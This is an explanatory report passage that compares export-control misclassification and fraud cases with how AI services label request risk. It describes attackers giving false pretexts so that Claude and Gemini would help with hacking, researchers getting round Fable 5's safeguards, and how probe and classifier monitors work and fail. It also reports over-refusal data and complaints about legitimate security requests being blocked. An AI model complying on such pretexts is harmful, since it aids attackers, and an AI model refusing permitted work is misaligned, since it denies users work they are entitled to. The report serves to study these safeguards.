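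The thermal camera maker FLIR, now called Teledyne FLIR, chose the right rule but miscalculated the value of its American components. In February 2026 it agreed to pay $1 million for 19 violations. BIS's *Order Relating to Teledyne FLIR LLC* attributes nine of them to cameras that FLIR built in Sweden with American components and sold to China in 2017 and 2018. The content rule requires the seller to count the market value of the whole American component. For its camera kits, FLIR counted only the heat-sensing array and ignored the electronics and mounting. For another component, the camera core, it left out the lens because a lens shipped alone would be EAR99.

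The difference can decide whether the American rules, the EAR, apply. Suppose that a finished camera sells for $1,000 and contains an American kit worth $300, of which the array accounts for $200. FLIR's method gives 20% American content, which keeps the camera outside the EAR, while the correct method gives 30%, which makes the camera subject to them. FLIR had calculated this way since at least 2013, and it reported itself after a 2018 review of some cameras revealed the problem.

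FLIR also deliberately manipulated the same calculation. In 2018 it agreed on a "market collaboration fee" with a Chinese drone manufacturer, partly to raise the price of a drone camera until its American content fell below 25%. BIS charged this as evasion, although the resulting percentage looked the same as one calculated honestly.

Eight more of the violations followed a rule change. In June 2024 BIS began to put addresses without company names on the Entity List, because shell companies at the same address kept shipping restricted goods. Teledyne asked its screening software vendor whether the software would catch the new entries, and the vendor said it was working on it. Between 19 June and 12 December Teledyne sent eight shipments of thermal cameras to a listed address in Hong Kong. The cameras' ECCN, 6A993, was correct throughout. An employee noticed the problem in February 2025.

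Suspending old clearances until someone rechecked them under the new rule would have prevented those eight shipments. It wouldn't have helped Bosch, whose staff rechecked after the rule changed and got the wrong answer. Each time a supplier contradicted its advice, Bosch needed a second review by someone other than the managers who had relied on that advice.

### Why the surviving errors favour a sale

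All these mistakes favoured the seller, but that alone proves little. BIS doesn't penalise a company for seeking a licence it didn't need, so over-labelling rarely appears in enforcement records.

Honest mistakes probably understate risk more often than they overstate it, because a company has more reason to look for mistakes that lose it sales. Suppose its staff make 100 honest mistakes, 50 that rate the risk too high and 50 that rate it too low. If complaints from the sales team get 80% of the high ratings corrected and the low ones all remain, 50 of the remaining 60 mistakes understate the risk.

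Bosch gave less scrutiny to advice that permitted sales than to advice that would have stopped them. BIS found that the company had no adequate way to get compliance advice independently reviewed, so the email that permitted sales stood for four years. The February 2021 advice that would have stopped them was rebutted immediately. Rechecking a random share of the "no licence needed" decisions would have evened out the scrutiny.

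### Users who don't know that a request is sensitive

An exporter has a legal duty to get its decision right and a published list to consult. Most users of AI services have neither, and may not realise that their words will help determine their request's risk tier. A student who asks how to make a virus grow better in a new type of cell may see only a routine laboratory problem, and so no reason to mention her supervisor or her university's safety rules. If the service treats an ordinary tone as a sign of low risk, it may rate her request too low even though she said nothing false.

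Direct evidence on how often this happens seems thin. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured over-labelling instead, using 2,390 real prompts from a competition in which American student teams defend computer networks against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them, counting vague or evasive answers as refusals. The rate was 30.5% for prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% for the rest.

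The models refused more often when students explained their purpose. They refused 21.8% of requests in which students said that they were defenders or that the exercise was authorised, against 11.6% of requests without such a statement. Some of that gap may exist because students explained themselves mainly when the task was sensitive, but refusals also fell from 21.8% to 13.7% when the researchers removed the statements and tried the same tasks again. The models apparently treated honest explanations as a sign of risk, perhaps because attackers often claim to be authorised.

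Newer models may behave differently. The data included no attackers, so the study doesn't show whether this suspicion stops any. It does suggest a problem for schemes that rely on users' explanations. Honest users who find that explaining themselves gets them refused will stop doing it, and the service then loses the information it needs to distinguish them from anyone else.

One remedy is to rely less on the requester's explanation. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a method that trains a model to keep its answer within safe limits rather than to decide whether to refuse. In controlled experiments, the model gave safer answers than a comparison model trained to refuse when the intent of a request was unclear, and was about as safe when the intent was clearly harmless or clearly malicious. With this training, a model might give the student with the virus question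 general guidance whether or not she explained why she was asking.

*OpenSafeIntent* (2026) is a test set that presents the same underlying task with a benign, an unclear or a malicious purpose, so researchers can separate the effect of the purpose from that of the task. They can't use its constructed prompts to measure how often real users misjudge their own requests.

### One stated purpose for every later request

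Businesses that build products on AI models, called operators, come closer to repeating Bosch's mistake. Suppose an operator truthfully states in its system prompt, the standing instructions it gives the model, that all its customers are vetted security professionals. A year later, its sales team opens a free trial to the public, and nobody remembers to update the system prompt. The model keeps treating each new user as a professional, much as Bosch's staff kept releasing orders.

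Studies of outdated operator statements seem scarce, but recent work has examined how system prompts affect refusals. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models the same safe and unsafe requests under different system prompts to find out whether a prompt helps a model tell the two apart or only makes it more or less willing to refuse.

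They borrowed two measures from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and F the share of safe requests that it refuses. The function z converts each share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Then

- d′ = z(H) − z(F), which is higher when the model separates unsafe from safe requests better;
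- c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], which is lower when the model refuses more readily.

System prompts mostly changed c, the models' threshold for refusing. It averaged 0.302 under prompts that stressed refusing harmful requests and 0.553 under prompts that stressed answering, and all 13 models shifted in that direction. Prompt type accounted for 28.6% of the variation in c that other factors left unexplained, but only 8.0% of the corresponding variation in d′, which measures how well models distinguish the requests. More explicit instructions made models refuse more without reliably improving d′.

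A model with a d′ of 2.4, close to the averages in the study, would refuse about 82% of unsafe requests and 7% of safe ones when c is 0.302. When c is 0.553, it would refuse about 74% of unsafe requests and 4% of safe ones. With the second prompt, the model refuses fewer honest users but also lets through more dangerous requests.

An operator's description of its customers may work in a similar way, by making the model more lenient with everybody. The inference is loose, because the prompts in the study set safety priorities and didn't describe a business or its users. The study also tested the three most advanced models on only 28 to 30 requests each, against 850 for the other ten. The description could also have the opposite effect. Campbell and colleagues warn that a system prompt presenting an AI agent as authorised to do security work might increase refusals, as the students' own statements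 did. A designer has to test how a given statement affects a given model before relying on it.

An error in a system prompt, in either direction, applies to every conversation until somebody corrects it. An operator can reduce the danger by recording which facts its description of users depends on, such as who is allowed to sign up, and reviewing the description when those facts change. Users may also reveal the error, as Bosch's suppliers did. If someone on the free trial mentions that she is a beginner with no employer, the service can tighten its safeguards for her and also ask the operator whether the description still holds for everyone else.

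## False labels given on purpose

An operator with an outdated description of its customers may correct it once somebody points out the error. A party that lies to get a lower risk tier already knows the truth, so better training and clearer rules won't change what it says, but the prospect of being caught and penalized might.

### A lock that never worked

The camera maker FLIR wanted to sell a small heat-sensing array, the part of a thermal camera that forms the picture. In 2012 the US government generally treated such arrays as military items under the ITAR export rules. FLIR asked the State Department for a commodity jurisdiction determination that would put the array under the looser EAR. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Settlement Agreement* (2021), FLIR made two false claims while seeking that determination.

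From the first meeting in November 2012, officials worried that somebody could adapt the array for a weapon sight. FLIR told them that it had developed an electronic "handshake" that let the array work only with FLIR's own camera electronics, and that the array would be "effectively useless" without them. The Defense Department asked for details, and FLIR sent a white paper. In October 2013 BIS asked FLIR to verify that it had designed the array this way, and a senior trade compliance representative said that it had. But FLIR never got the handshake to work, and it later made cameras that used the array without it.

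FLIR also claimed, in its request of April 2013, that it had designed the array "specifically for insertion into commercial smartphones". But it had been considering other markets since at least December 2012, and its internal presentations named several other products. In September 2013, while the request was still under review, FLIR took a pre-production camera containing the array to a defence trade show in London, where it worked with a Norwegian defence customer.

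The State Department ruled in FLIR's favour that December. It was the first time the government had officially recognised an array like this as dual-use rather than military. FLIR then made its first sale of the new cameras to the Norwegian customer, for use in tiny drones.

FLIR admitted the allegations, though the two claims may not have been equally dishonest. When the company first described the handshake, its engineers may have expected to finish it, but by October 2013 FLIR was vouching for a feature that didn't exist. The smartphone claim is harder to explain as optimism, because it contradicted the company's own plans.

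The State Department issued the label after the Commerce and Defense Departments had reviewed the array's technical characteristics, so this wasn't strictly self-classification. The officials asked good questions, but they depended on FLIR for the answers. Switching on an array without FLIR's electronics might have exposed the missing lock, but no test of the array could have revealed whom FLIR planned to sell it to.

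Under export rules, a statement like FLIR's continues in effect, so a company must tell officials in writing as soon as it learns that a material fact or its own intention has changed. FLIR reported its false statements several years after the ruling. In December 2018 the government upheld the array's classification, despite what the Bureau of Industry and Security calls "continued concerns" about FLIR's presentations. The Bureau doesn't explain the decision. Perhaps the array's measured performance alone justified the lower tier, or perhaps officials were reluctant to reclassify a part five years after clearing it. FLIR paid $307,922 and had to complete two audits.

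### Machines finished in Korea

Applied Materials, a Californian manufacturer of chip-making equipment, sold ion implanters to SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. These machines fire charged atoms into silicon to change its electrical properties. On 25 September 2020, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) informed Applied by letter that it needed a licence to send SMIC certain items, including implanter equipment. In December, BIS put SMIC on the Entity List, which extended the requirement to all items subject to the Export Administration Regulations.

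Applied requested licences but didn't wait for them. It had been building the equipment in Gloucester, Massachusetts, and shipping it straight to China. Now it built the equipment partway in Gloucester, sent it with the remaining parts to its South Korean subsidiary for assembly and testing, and shipped it from there to SMIC. Applied reasoned that the work in Korea made the equipment foreign, and so outside the EAR unless the content rule or the foreign direct product rule applied.

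The Bureau of Industry and Security rejected the theory. Its *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* lists 54 shipments from Korea between March 2021 and June 2022 and two attempted shipments before or after that period, together worth $126.3 million. Applied admitted the conduct and agreed to pay $252.5 million. As in the Bosch case, the classification was correct throughout (the main equipment was ECCN 3B991), and the mistake, or the pretence, was about where the machines came from.

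The first reason to think Applied made a legal error is that it didn't invent its theory. Under customs law, a product's country of origin for purposes such as tariffs depends on whether the product was "substantially transformed" abroad. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff, courts look for a new name, character or use, and they may consider how many hours of labour the work took. Applied's trade compliance group also counted labour hours. It wrote a checklist based on the customs test and set its software to block every shipment to SMIC until somebody confirmed that it met the checklist. But the EAR does not contain this test.

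BIS's order has a section on Applied's "misunderstanding" and says the company's beliefs "were mistaken". BIS charged Applied with shipping without a licence and attempting to do so. It didn't charge Applied with evasion, though it did bring that charge over FLIR's "market collaboration fee" in the 2026 case. The Department of Justice and the Securities and Exchange Commission also closed their investigations without action, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials over Alleged Unauthorized Reexports* (2026).

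The same law firm nevertheless writes that BIS cited "evidence of active evasion", and the order contains much that supports this view. The day after the letter arrived, a managing director told employees that "we need to go into hyper drive" on Korea. Applied used the Korean process only for SMIC and expanded the Gloucester plant to supply its other customers. Some modules went to Korea, sat in storage unmodified, and then went on to China. Losing SMIC's implanter orders would have cost Applied $112 million to $150 million a year in revenue, and losing all of SMIC's business would have cost it more than $1 billion.

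Applied's experience with export licences supports either reading. It had sought more than 1,100 of them, including hundreds for SMIC, which suggests that it didn't mean to ignore the law. But with that much experience, it also knew how to ask BIS for an advisory opinion, and nothing in the order indicates that it asked for one about Korea.

Nobody disputes that Applied moved the work to keep selling without a licence. Avoiding a licence requirement isn't necessarily illegal. Nvidia redesigned a product for the same reason, and the resulting A800 really was outside the tier. Applied's machines, however, hadn't changed in any way that mattered under the EAR. It is less clear whether its staff knew this. BIS quotes no employee who doubted the theory, so the published evidence is consistent with staff who wanted a particular answer and stopped checking once they had it. A designer who needs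 to separate lies from mistakes should expect many cases to fall in between.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) imposed a $252 million penalty on Applied Materials, the largest the statute allowed. According to the bureau's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026), the compliance employees and senior executives responsible no longer work for the company. Fisher-Owens, an export-control lawyer, suggested to Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions risk, that BIS set the penalty so high partly because it expects large firms to disregard small fines.

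### Chips sold to a company that barely existed

Intent is easier to establish when someone has hidden the facts. Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. They falsified the descriptions of the goods and recipients in the shipping papers, and sent chips to mainland China and Hong Kong. More than $50 million in transfers from China helped pay for the scheme.

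Hao Global had been inactive for almost ten years when Hsu began buying chips through it in October 2024. He operated from a vacant office suite with a fake address, according to Covering Katy's *Fort Bend Man Pleads Guilty to Smuggling AI Chips to China*. Lenovo, the seller, told The Wire China that it had made an ordinary domestic sale to a customer who falsified "their identity, paperwork, and compliance assurances". Court documents don't indicate that Lenovo took part in the smuggling. If its account is right, Lenovo decided honestly based on false information, as a model does when it believes a lying user.

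The same investigation led to charges against Fanyue Gong, the owner of a New York technology company. The Department of Justice alleges that people working for Gong removed Nvidia's labels from chips in American warehouses and replaced them with labels bearing the name of a fake company, "SANDKYAN". It also alleges that the export papers described the chips as generic computer parts. Hsu has admitted his crimes, but the claims about Gong are allegations.

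Other prosecutors have described similar conduct on a larger scale. In October 2026 they charged Greg Lui, a Californian businessman, with smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) quotes a prosecutor alleging "false paperwork and shipments through third countries". EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes another case, in which the indictment alleges that a Taiwanese broker and others used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers between machines the night before an official inspection. The broker pleaded guilty to four counts in November 2026. The servers came from Super Micro Computer, which isn't a defendant.

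These people had to falsify several details, including the product, the buyer and the destination. Their false documents had to agree with each other, and an investigator could later compare each one with the goods or with a bank transfer. FLIR's false claim about smartphones gave investigators less to compare, because it was about the company's plans.

### What a lie costs in the export trade

Economists usually treat deterrence as a comparison between the gain from an offence and its expected cost. Let G be the profit from a false label, S everything the liar pays if caught, and p the chance of being caught. Then lying pays on average when

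G > p × S

and the break-even chance of detection is G ÷ S. If the real chance is lower than that, a company that cares only about money comes out ahead by lying.

Bosch's case provides realistic figures, although prosecutors never showed that Bosch lied. The Department of Justice put Bosch's pre-tax profit on the sales to Huawei at $11.43 million. Bosch had to surrender that profit and pay BIS a $36.18 million penalty, but the two overlapped. Of the money paid to BIS, $7.83 million also counted towards the surrendered profit, and BIS credited the remaining $3.6 million of the profit against its penalty. Bosch therefore paid $36.18 million in all. Dividing the profit by that sum gives a break-even chance of 31.6%.

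Someone caught lying would probably pay more than Bosch did. BIS halved Bosch's penalty because the company had reported itself and cooperated, according to Rosenbaum, Townsend and colleagues (2026) in *DOJ's National Security Division Issues First Declination Under New Corporate Enforcement Policy*. The civil maximum for each violation is $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, according to the copy of the statute published by CustomsMobile. A U.S. Senate bill, *To amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018*, would raise those figures to $1.2 million and four times the value.

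| Total payment, as a multiple of the $72.4 million of goods | Payment | Break-even chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Half (what Bosch paid) | $36.2 million | 31.6% |
| Equal (without the reduction) | $72.4 million | 15.8% |
| Twice (the present maximum) | $144.7 million | 7.9% |
| Four times (the Senate bill) | $289.5 million | 3.9% |

If the penalty is k times the value of the goods and the profit margin is m, the break-even chance of detection is m ÷ k, whatever the size of the deal. Bosch's margin was 15.8%, but a seller with a 40% margin could expect to profit from lying at the present maximum penalty whenever the chance of detection was below 20%. Penalties tied to the value of the goods therefore deter sellers with the highest margins least.

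FLIR's 2021 penalty of $307,922 looks very small by this measure. The false statements got FLIR a label it could use for every later sale of the array. If they earned the company more than the penalty in profit, they would have been profitable even if detection had been certain, leaving aside the cost of the audits and any damage to its reputation. They may have earned nothing, because officials might have granted the same label without them.

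A penalty of twice the machines' value wiped out any profit Applied Materials could have made on them. But the company also feared that SMIC would switch to foreign suppliers for good, and a calculation based only on the profit from illegal sales leaves out the value of keeping a customer. It also leaves out sanctions other than fines. BIS suspended a three-year ban on Applied's exports, which it can activate if the company doesn't pay or complete its audits. Applied made about 90% of its revenue overseas, so that threat may matter more than a fine worth about 1% of one year's revenue. Individuals who wilfully violate the rules can go to prison for up to 20 years.

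The weakest input is p, because BIS can count the violations it finds, but nobody can count the ones it misses. Each additional sale also gives investigators another chance to discover the scheme. If each sale independently has a 0.5% chance of exposing it, the total chance over 100 sales is about 39%. In practice the chances aren't independent, because one set of false papers may satisfy every inspector who sees it. Still, an exporter that lies for years under its own name has to keep avoiding discovery while its possible penalty grows.

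### When the penalty is a closed account

The heaviest penalty an AI service can impose on its own for lying about a request is usually closing the user's account, since it can't fine or imprison her. If she can open another account, S is the cost of replacing the closed one.

If a new account costs $20 and the service detects half of all false requests, closing the account each time, the expected cost of a lie is $10. A user gains by lying whenever the answer is worth more than that to them. Even if the service detects every lie, the expected cost rises only to $20, and the user keeps the answer if the account is closed after the service has responded. Blocking the answer is therefore far more effective here than punishing the request, whereas a large enough export penalty can deter a sale that officials would never have stopped in time.

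A replaceable account also keeps a user's risk from building up. With a 10% chance of detection per request, a user gets caught once in every ten false requests on average, and then starts again with a clean record. Hao Global served Hsu in much the same way, since it was a dormant company he could use and abandon. But investigators found Hsu himself, and he faced up to ten years in prison. An AI service, by contrast, may know only a user's email address and payment card.

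Closing accounts for false labels can deter honest users more than attackers. A penetration tester who relies on a model for her daily work loses a great deal if the service wrongly decides that she lied, so she may avoid legitimate requests, while an attacker with a spare account loses very little. Identity checks can reduce this imbalance by making accounts harder to replace. Rewarding honest use with benefits that a new account lacks, such as higher limits, also helps.

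Criminal law still applies to what people do with a model's answers. Breaking into a company's network is a crime whatever the attacker told the model. But the threat of prosecution does little to deter people whom the police can't identify or who work for their own government.

Anthropic described such a case in *Disrupting the First Reported AI-Orchestrated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (November 2025). It detected the campaign that September and attributed it to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The attackers claimed to work for a legitimate security firm doing defensive tests. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a few. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few decision points.

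Anthropic banned the accounts as it identified them and warned the organisations affected. For a group with a government behind it, replacing the accounts was probably a minor expense. Anthropic's report describes misuse of its own product, and some security researchers complained that it gave too little technical detail for outsiders to check. Readers also can't tell how much the false claim mattered, because Anthropic didn't report what Claude would have done without it. A requester can also divide a harmful task into parts that each look harmless, so none seems to need a higher tier.

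*GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025), a report from Google's Threat Intelligence Group, describes a hacker linked to China whose request Google's Gemini model at first refused. The hacker then gave a false, innocent reason for asking, and Gemini supplied information that could help an attacker. This is one incident rather than an experiment, but it allows a rough comparison of Gemini's responses before and after the false reason, which Anthropic's case doesn't. A false description of the requester doesn't necessarily hide everything else in the request. The same report describes Iranian hackers who posed as students but revealed details of their own control server while asking for help with their code, which helped Google disrupt their operation.

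### How much a claim changes the answer

Experiments can separate the effect of a user's claim from that of the task by keeping the request the same and changing only the user's apparent identity. *Who's Asking?* (Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) did this by attributing different personas to the user. Whether a model gave harmful content depended heavily on the persona, and some personas led it to interpret a dangerous question more charitably. Altering the model's internal activity directly had a stronger effect than describing the user in words, but an ordinary user of a commercial service can't do that.

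Models have also responded to details with no bearing on risk. In *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (2024), Li, Chen and Saphra gave GPT-3.5 short biographies of imaginary users and made requests in their names. Refusals varied with the user's stated age, sex and ethnicity, and even with which American football team the user supported. GPT-3.5 is very old, so the result may not hold for current models, but it shows why a designer should test irrelevant claims alongside relevant ones. If supporting a football team changes refusals as much as a job title does, the job title isn't working as evidence about risk.

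A plausible context doesn't always make a model more willing to comply. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2025) built *CASE-Bench*, a test that pairs questions with descriptions of the circumstances, including who is asking. The circumstances strongly affected whether people thought an answer was safe. Models often disagreed with people's judgements, and commercial models tended to refuse in circumstances that people considered safe. In Campbell and colleagues' study of student defenders, models refused more often when requests included statements of authorisation. The effect of claiming a false role depends on the model, the task and the claim, and developers can change it with the next round of training, so these results don't support a single figure for it.

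It can be reasonable to suspect an unsupported claim even if most people who make it are honest. Suppose 990 honest users and 10 attackers request exploit code, and 20% of the honest users and 80% of the attackers say they are security professionals. Then 198 honest users and 8 attackers make the claim. Attackers are 3.9% of those who make it but only 1% of all requesters, so the claim nearly quadruples the chance that a request is malicious. Yet a service that refused everyone who made the claim would turn away about 25 honest users for each attacker.

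These proportions would change with the service's policy. If claiming the role unlocks better answers, attackers have a strong reason to claim it, and more honest users will claim it too. Once both groups make the claim equally often, it does not help distinguish them. It stays informative only if making it is harder or riskier for a liar than for an honest user. Export law makes lying riskier by punishing the false statement itself, as it did with FLIR, although the punishment in that case was small.

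Typing a false claim into a prompt takes the same effort as typing a true one. A service can still use the claim to decide how technical an answer should be or which examples would help, as long as the claim doesn't change the request's risk tier. Before letting the claim lower the tier, the designer should work out what a liar would gain from the extra answers and what the service could make her lose.

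## Leaving the label to the model

A service that can't rely on what users say about themselves usually has the answering model, a separate safety classifier, or both classify how risky a request is. Anthropic uses both in Claude Fable 5, sends many flagged requests to a weaker model, and has published some figures on how well this works. OpenAI runs a similar system for Codex, its programming agent.

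### When the answering model judges

In the simplest arrangement, only the model that answers a request classifies its risk. Developers train the model with examples of what to answer and what to refuse. It can use the whole conversation to decide, and the service doesn't need to run a separate check.

Anthropic tests this judgement in seven languages, using harmful requests and harmless ones on sensitive subjects. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the model it released in September, gives results for it without its separate classifiers. With no system prompt, the model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of the harmful requests and refused none of the harmless ones. With the safety instructions it receives on claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, it responded harmlessly to 99.53% of the harmful requests but refused 0.34% of the harmless ones.

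Gupta and Tanwisuth found that system prompts mostly change how readily a model refuses. The claude.ai instructions made Fable 5.1 refuse more readily, which reduced harmful answers by nearly five percentage points and increased mistaken refusals by only about a third of a point.

Some of the harmful answers came from a model that had identified the risk. In one test about illegal drugs, it declined to name the dose for an injection but then gave specific details on how to inject more safely. Anthropic grades strictly, and many answers of this kind discouraged drug use. Still, the model had treated the question as high-risk and the related details as acceptable.

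In long conversations, Anthropic's reviewers found that the model sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. The model's risk label can therefore change several times in one conversation, and since the model doesn't usually write the label down, nobody can see afterwards when or why it changed.

### What a separate classifier reads

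A separate classifier doesn't have to write an answer, so its developers can train it only to sort requests and can choose what it reads. If it reads the user's message, it can stop a request before the model writes anything, but the message doesn't always show how dangerous the answer will be. Someone who asks why a program crashes might get a one-line repair or code that turns the crash into an attack. A classifier that reads the answer can tell those apart, but it runs as the answer appears, so the user may already have part of the answer before the classifier blocks it. Reading the whole conversation helps with tasks that become dangerous gradually, but it takes more computing and gives the classifier more harmless text that it might wrongly flag.

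Fable 5's checks cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. Text the user never typed can therefore trigger a block.

For security requests the checks have two stages, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 describes. A small program called a probe first reads the model's activations, the numbers that the model computes internally as it processes text. In its simplest form, a probe multiplies each activation h by a weight w and flags the text when

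w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ > t

Training sets the weights, and the developers choose the threshold t. The probe uses activations that the model already computes to answer, so it takes little extra compute and can screen all traffic. If the probe flags an exchange, a separate language model checks it. The two results together determine whether the service blocks the conversation.

The probe partly depends on the model it monitors. It uses the model's internal representation of the request, though not the model's decision about whether to help. If a false story changes that representation, it may change the probe's score too.

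Anthropic trained these classifiers on examples of prohibited exchanges and on variants that imitate attempts to get around the safeguards. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model works as an agent. One test used ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model had up to 300 turns, or steps, to build an attack on each flaw. The classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts (99.3%), after 27 turns on average. So the model had usually been working for some time before the flag, and Anthropic doesn't report how much of the attack it had finished by then.

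Fable 5.1's classifiers did so well on Anthropic's own collection of harmful security requests that the company calls the test saturated. A saturated test can't reveal rare misses, and it provides little information about borderline requests. Outside firms tested very similar safeguards on an older model. One of them, ALICE, couldn't get the model to complete any of the prohibited tasks but found that it blocked marginal dual-use requests inconsistently. Another, 10a Labs, found that the classifiers responded to the overall pattern of an operation once enough pieces had appeared together, and not only to alarming words.

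### Sending the request to a weaker model

When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request about attacking computers, the service normally passes it to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. The user sees a notice, and the reply shows which model wrote it. Opus then handles the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. After a switch back, the original request may set off the classifier again if it is still in the conversation. If the user has turned off automatic switching, a flag pauses the conversation instead.

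OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes a similar combination for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing passwords, and added classifiers that flag suspicious activity. OpenAI warns that these measures may affect developers doing honest security work, but gives no error rates. According to Vaughan's *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, a practitioner's guide that draws on OpenAI's documentation, the service sends flagged requests to the weaker GPT-5.2. After repeated flags, OpenAI can reroute all requests from that account until the user verifies their identity or the restriction lifts.

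Repeated flags are weaker evidence of misuse than they look. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests, and a developer makes 200 harmless requests a week. She has an 87% chance of at least one false flag and a 32% chance of three or more. If she writes login software, her requests resemble those of an attacker working on passwords, so her chances are probably higher, and the flags all have the same innocent cause.

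Rerouting a request to a weaker model is like selling a customer the 9-frame thermal camera because the 30-frame one needs a licence. An honest user still gets something useful, and an attacker gets less than she asked for. Anthropic measured the difference on flaws in the Firefox browser. Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 but without its security safeguards, produced a working attack in 88.4% of trials, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. CyberScoop points out that Opus 4.8 still has impressive dual-use security abilities, but its own safeguards may also block the rerouted request.

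The harm to honest users is harder to isolate. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* gives results from Agents' Last Exam, a test for AI agents. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, and the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. Given the combined rate of 22.0%, the safeguards must have diverted roughly 15% of the tasks. The diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the rest, so the gap of about five points is only a rough guide to what users lose.

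In ordinary use the share is smaller. At launch, Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The Hacker News (2026) noted that this figure includes justified blocks, so it puts an upper bound on the total disruption but doesn't measure how often the classifiers are wrong. The average also doesn't show which users are affected. Fable 5 at first sent most biology and chemistry questions to Opus, so biologists would have triggered the safeguards far more often than novelists.

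### A million requests, a hundred of them dangerous

A classifier with a low error rate can still be wrong nearly every time it flags a request. Suppose a service receives a million requests, 100 of which are dangerous, and its classifier catches 95% of the dangerous requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would miss 5 dangerous requests. It would flag the other 95 along with 9,999 harmless requests, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct.

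The reason is that harmless requests outnumber dangerous ones by about 10,000 to one. Let p be the share of requests that are dangerous, H the share of dangerous requests that the classifier flags, and F the share of harmless ones that it flags. The share of flags that are right is

pH ÷ [pH + (1 − p)F]

For half the flags to be right in this example, F would have to fall to about 0.0095%, or one flag for every 10,500 harmless requests. At the original rate, no person could sensibly investigate all 10,094 flags, which would take about 840 hours at five minutes each.

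Developers can reduce false flags by raising the threshold, but they then miss more of the dangerous requests. The table applies the signal detection model from the study of system prompts to the same imaginary classifier. Only the threshold changes, while the classifier's ability to tell the two groups apart, d′, stays at about 4.

| Share of harmless requests flagged | Dangerous requests caught, out of 100 | Harmless requests flagged | Harmless flags for each dangerous request caught |
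|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 60 | 100 | 2 |
| 0.1% | 81 | 1,000 | 12 |
| 1% | 95 | 10,000 | 105 |
| 5% | 99 | 50,000 | 505 |

Each additional dangerous request caught brings more false flags than the one before. Going from 0.1% to 1% catches 14 more dangerous requests, with about 640 extra false flags for each. Going from 1% to 5% catches only 4 more, with about 10,000 for each. That could still be worthwhile if a missed request might help somebody make a biological weapon and a false flag only sends a student to a slightly weaker model, but not if the dangerous requests were for help with petty vandalism. Real classifiers won't follow this curve exactly, but their developers face the same tradeoff whenever they change only the threshold.

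Two stages can produce the same result with less computing. Suppose the probe flags 99 of the 100 dangerous requests and 5% of the harmless ones. The slower language model then reads about 50,000 exchanges instead of a million. If it confirms 96% of the dangerous ones and 20% of the harmless ones, the service again ends up with 95 true flags and about 10,000 false ones. The language model never reads the one dangerous request that the probe missed, so a better language model wouldn't catch it either.

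These calculations all count a flag as false if the request was harmless, but under Anthropic's rules such a flag can be correct. For example, when Fable 5 blocks a penetration tester's harmless request for exploit code, the classifier has applied the tier correctly. Better training won't prevent such blocks, because the tier itself causes them.

### The complaints of June 2026

Security researchers complained about Fable 5 as soon as it came out. Valentina Palmiotti, who heads offensive research at IBM's X-Force, wrote that it "rejects any request that could be tangentially cyber related", even a request to read a blog post, according to SC Media. Matt Suiche, a security specialist, told TechCrunch that asking the model to "write secure code" set off the safeguards. Anthropic's four categories include secure coding as a benign use, which its classifiers aren't meant to block.

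The problem had also occurred earlier, and at more than one company. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes asking Claude Code that April about settings for git hooks, small scripts that run automatically when programmers record changes to their code. An earlier model's safeguards blocked the question. According to Vaughan, a Codex user reported in the same month that they had received a security flag while reorganising the user interface of their own program. OpenAI replied that the report would help tune the classifier.

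By contrast, Endor Labs, a software security company, gave 200 security-related coding tasks to Fable 5 and met no content-policy blocks. The results are compatible, because people post about the requests that fail, and a test of 200 tasks can miss an uncommon error. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of such tasks would have a 13% chance of flagging none of them. The test does make it unlikely that Fable 5 was blocking a large share of ordinary secure coding. It is weaker evidence about the work that Palmiotti's team does, much of which Anthropic meant to block.

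Anthropic had warned at launch that its cautiously tuned safeguards would sometimes block harmless requests. It soon faced a complaint that they also missed harmful ones. On 12 June the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had got around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The order required Anthropic to keep the models from foreign nationals. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

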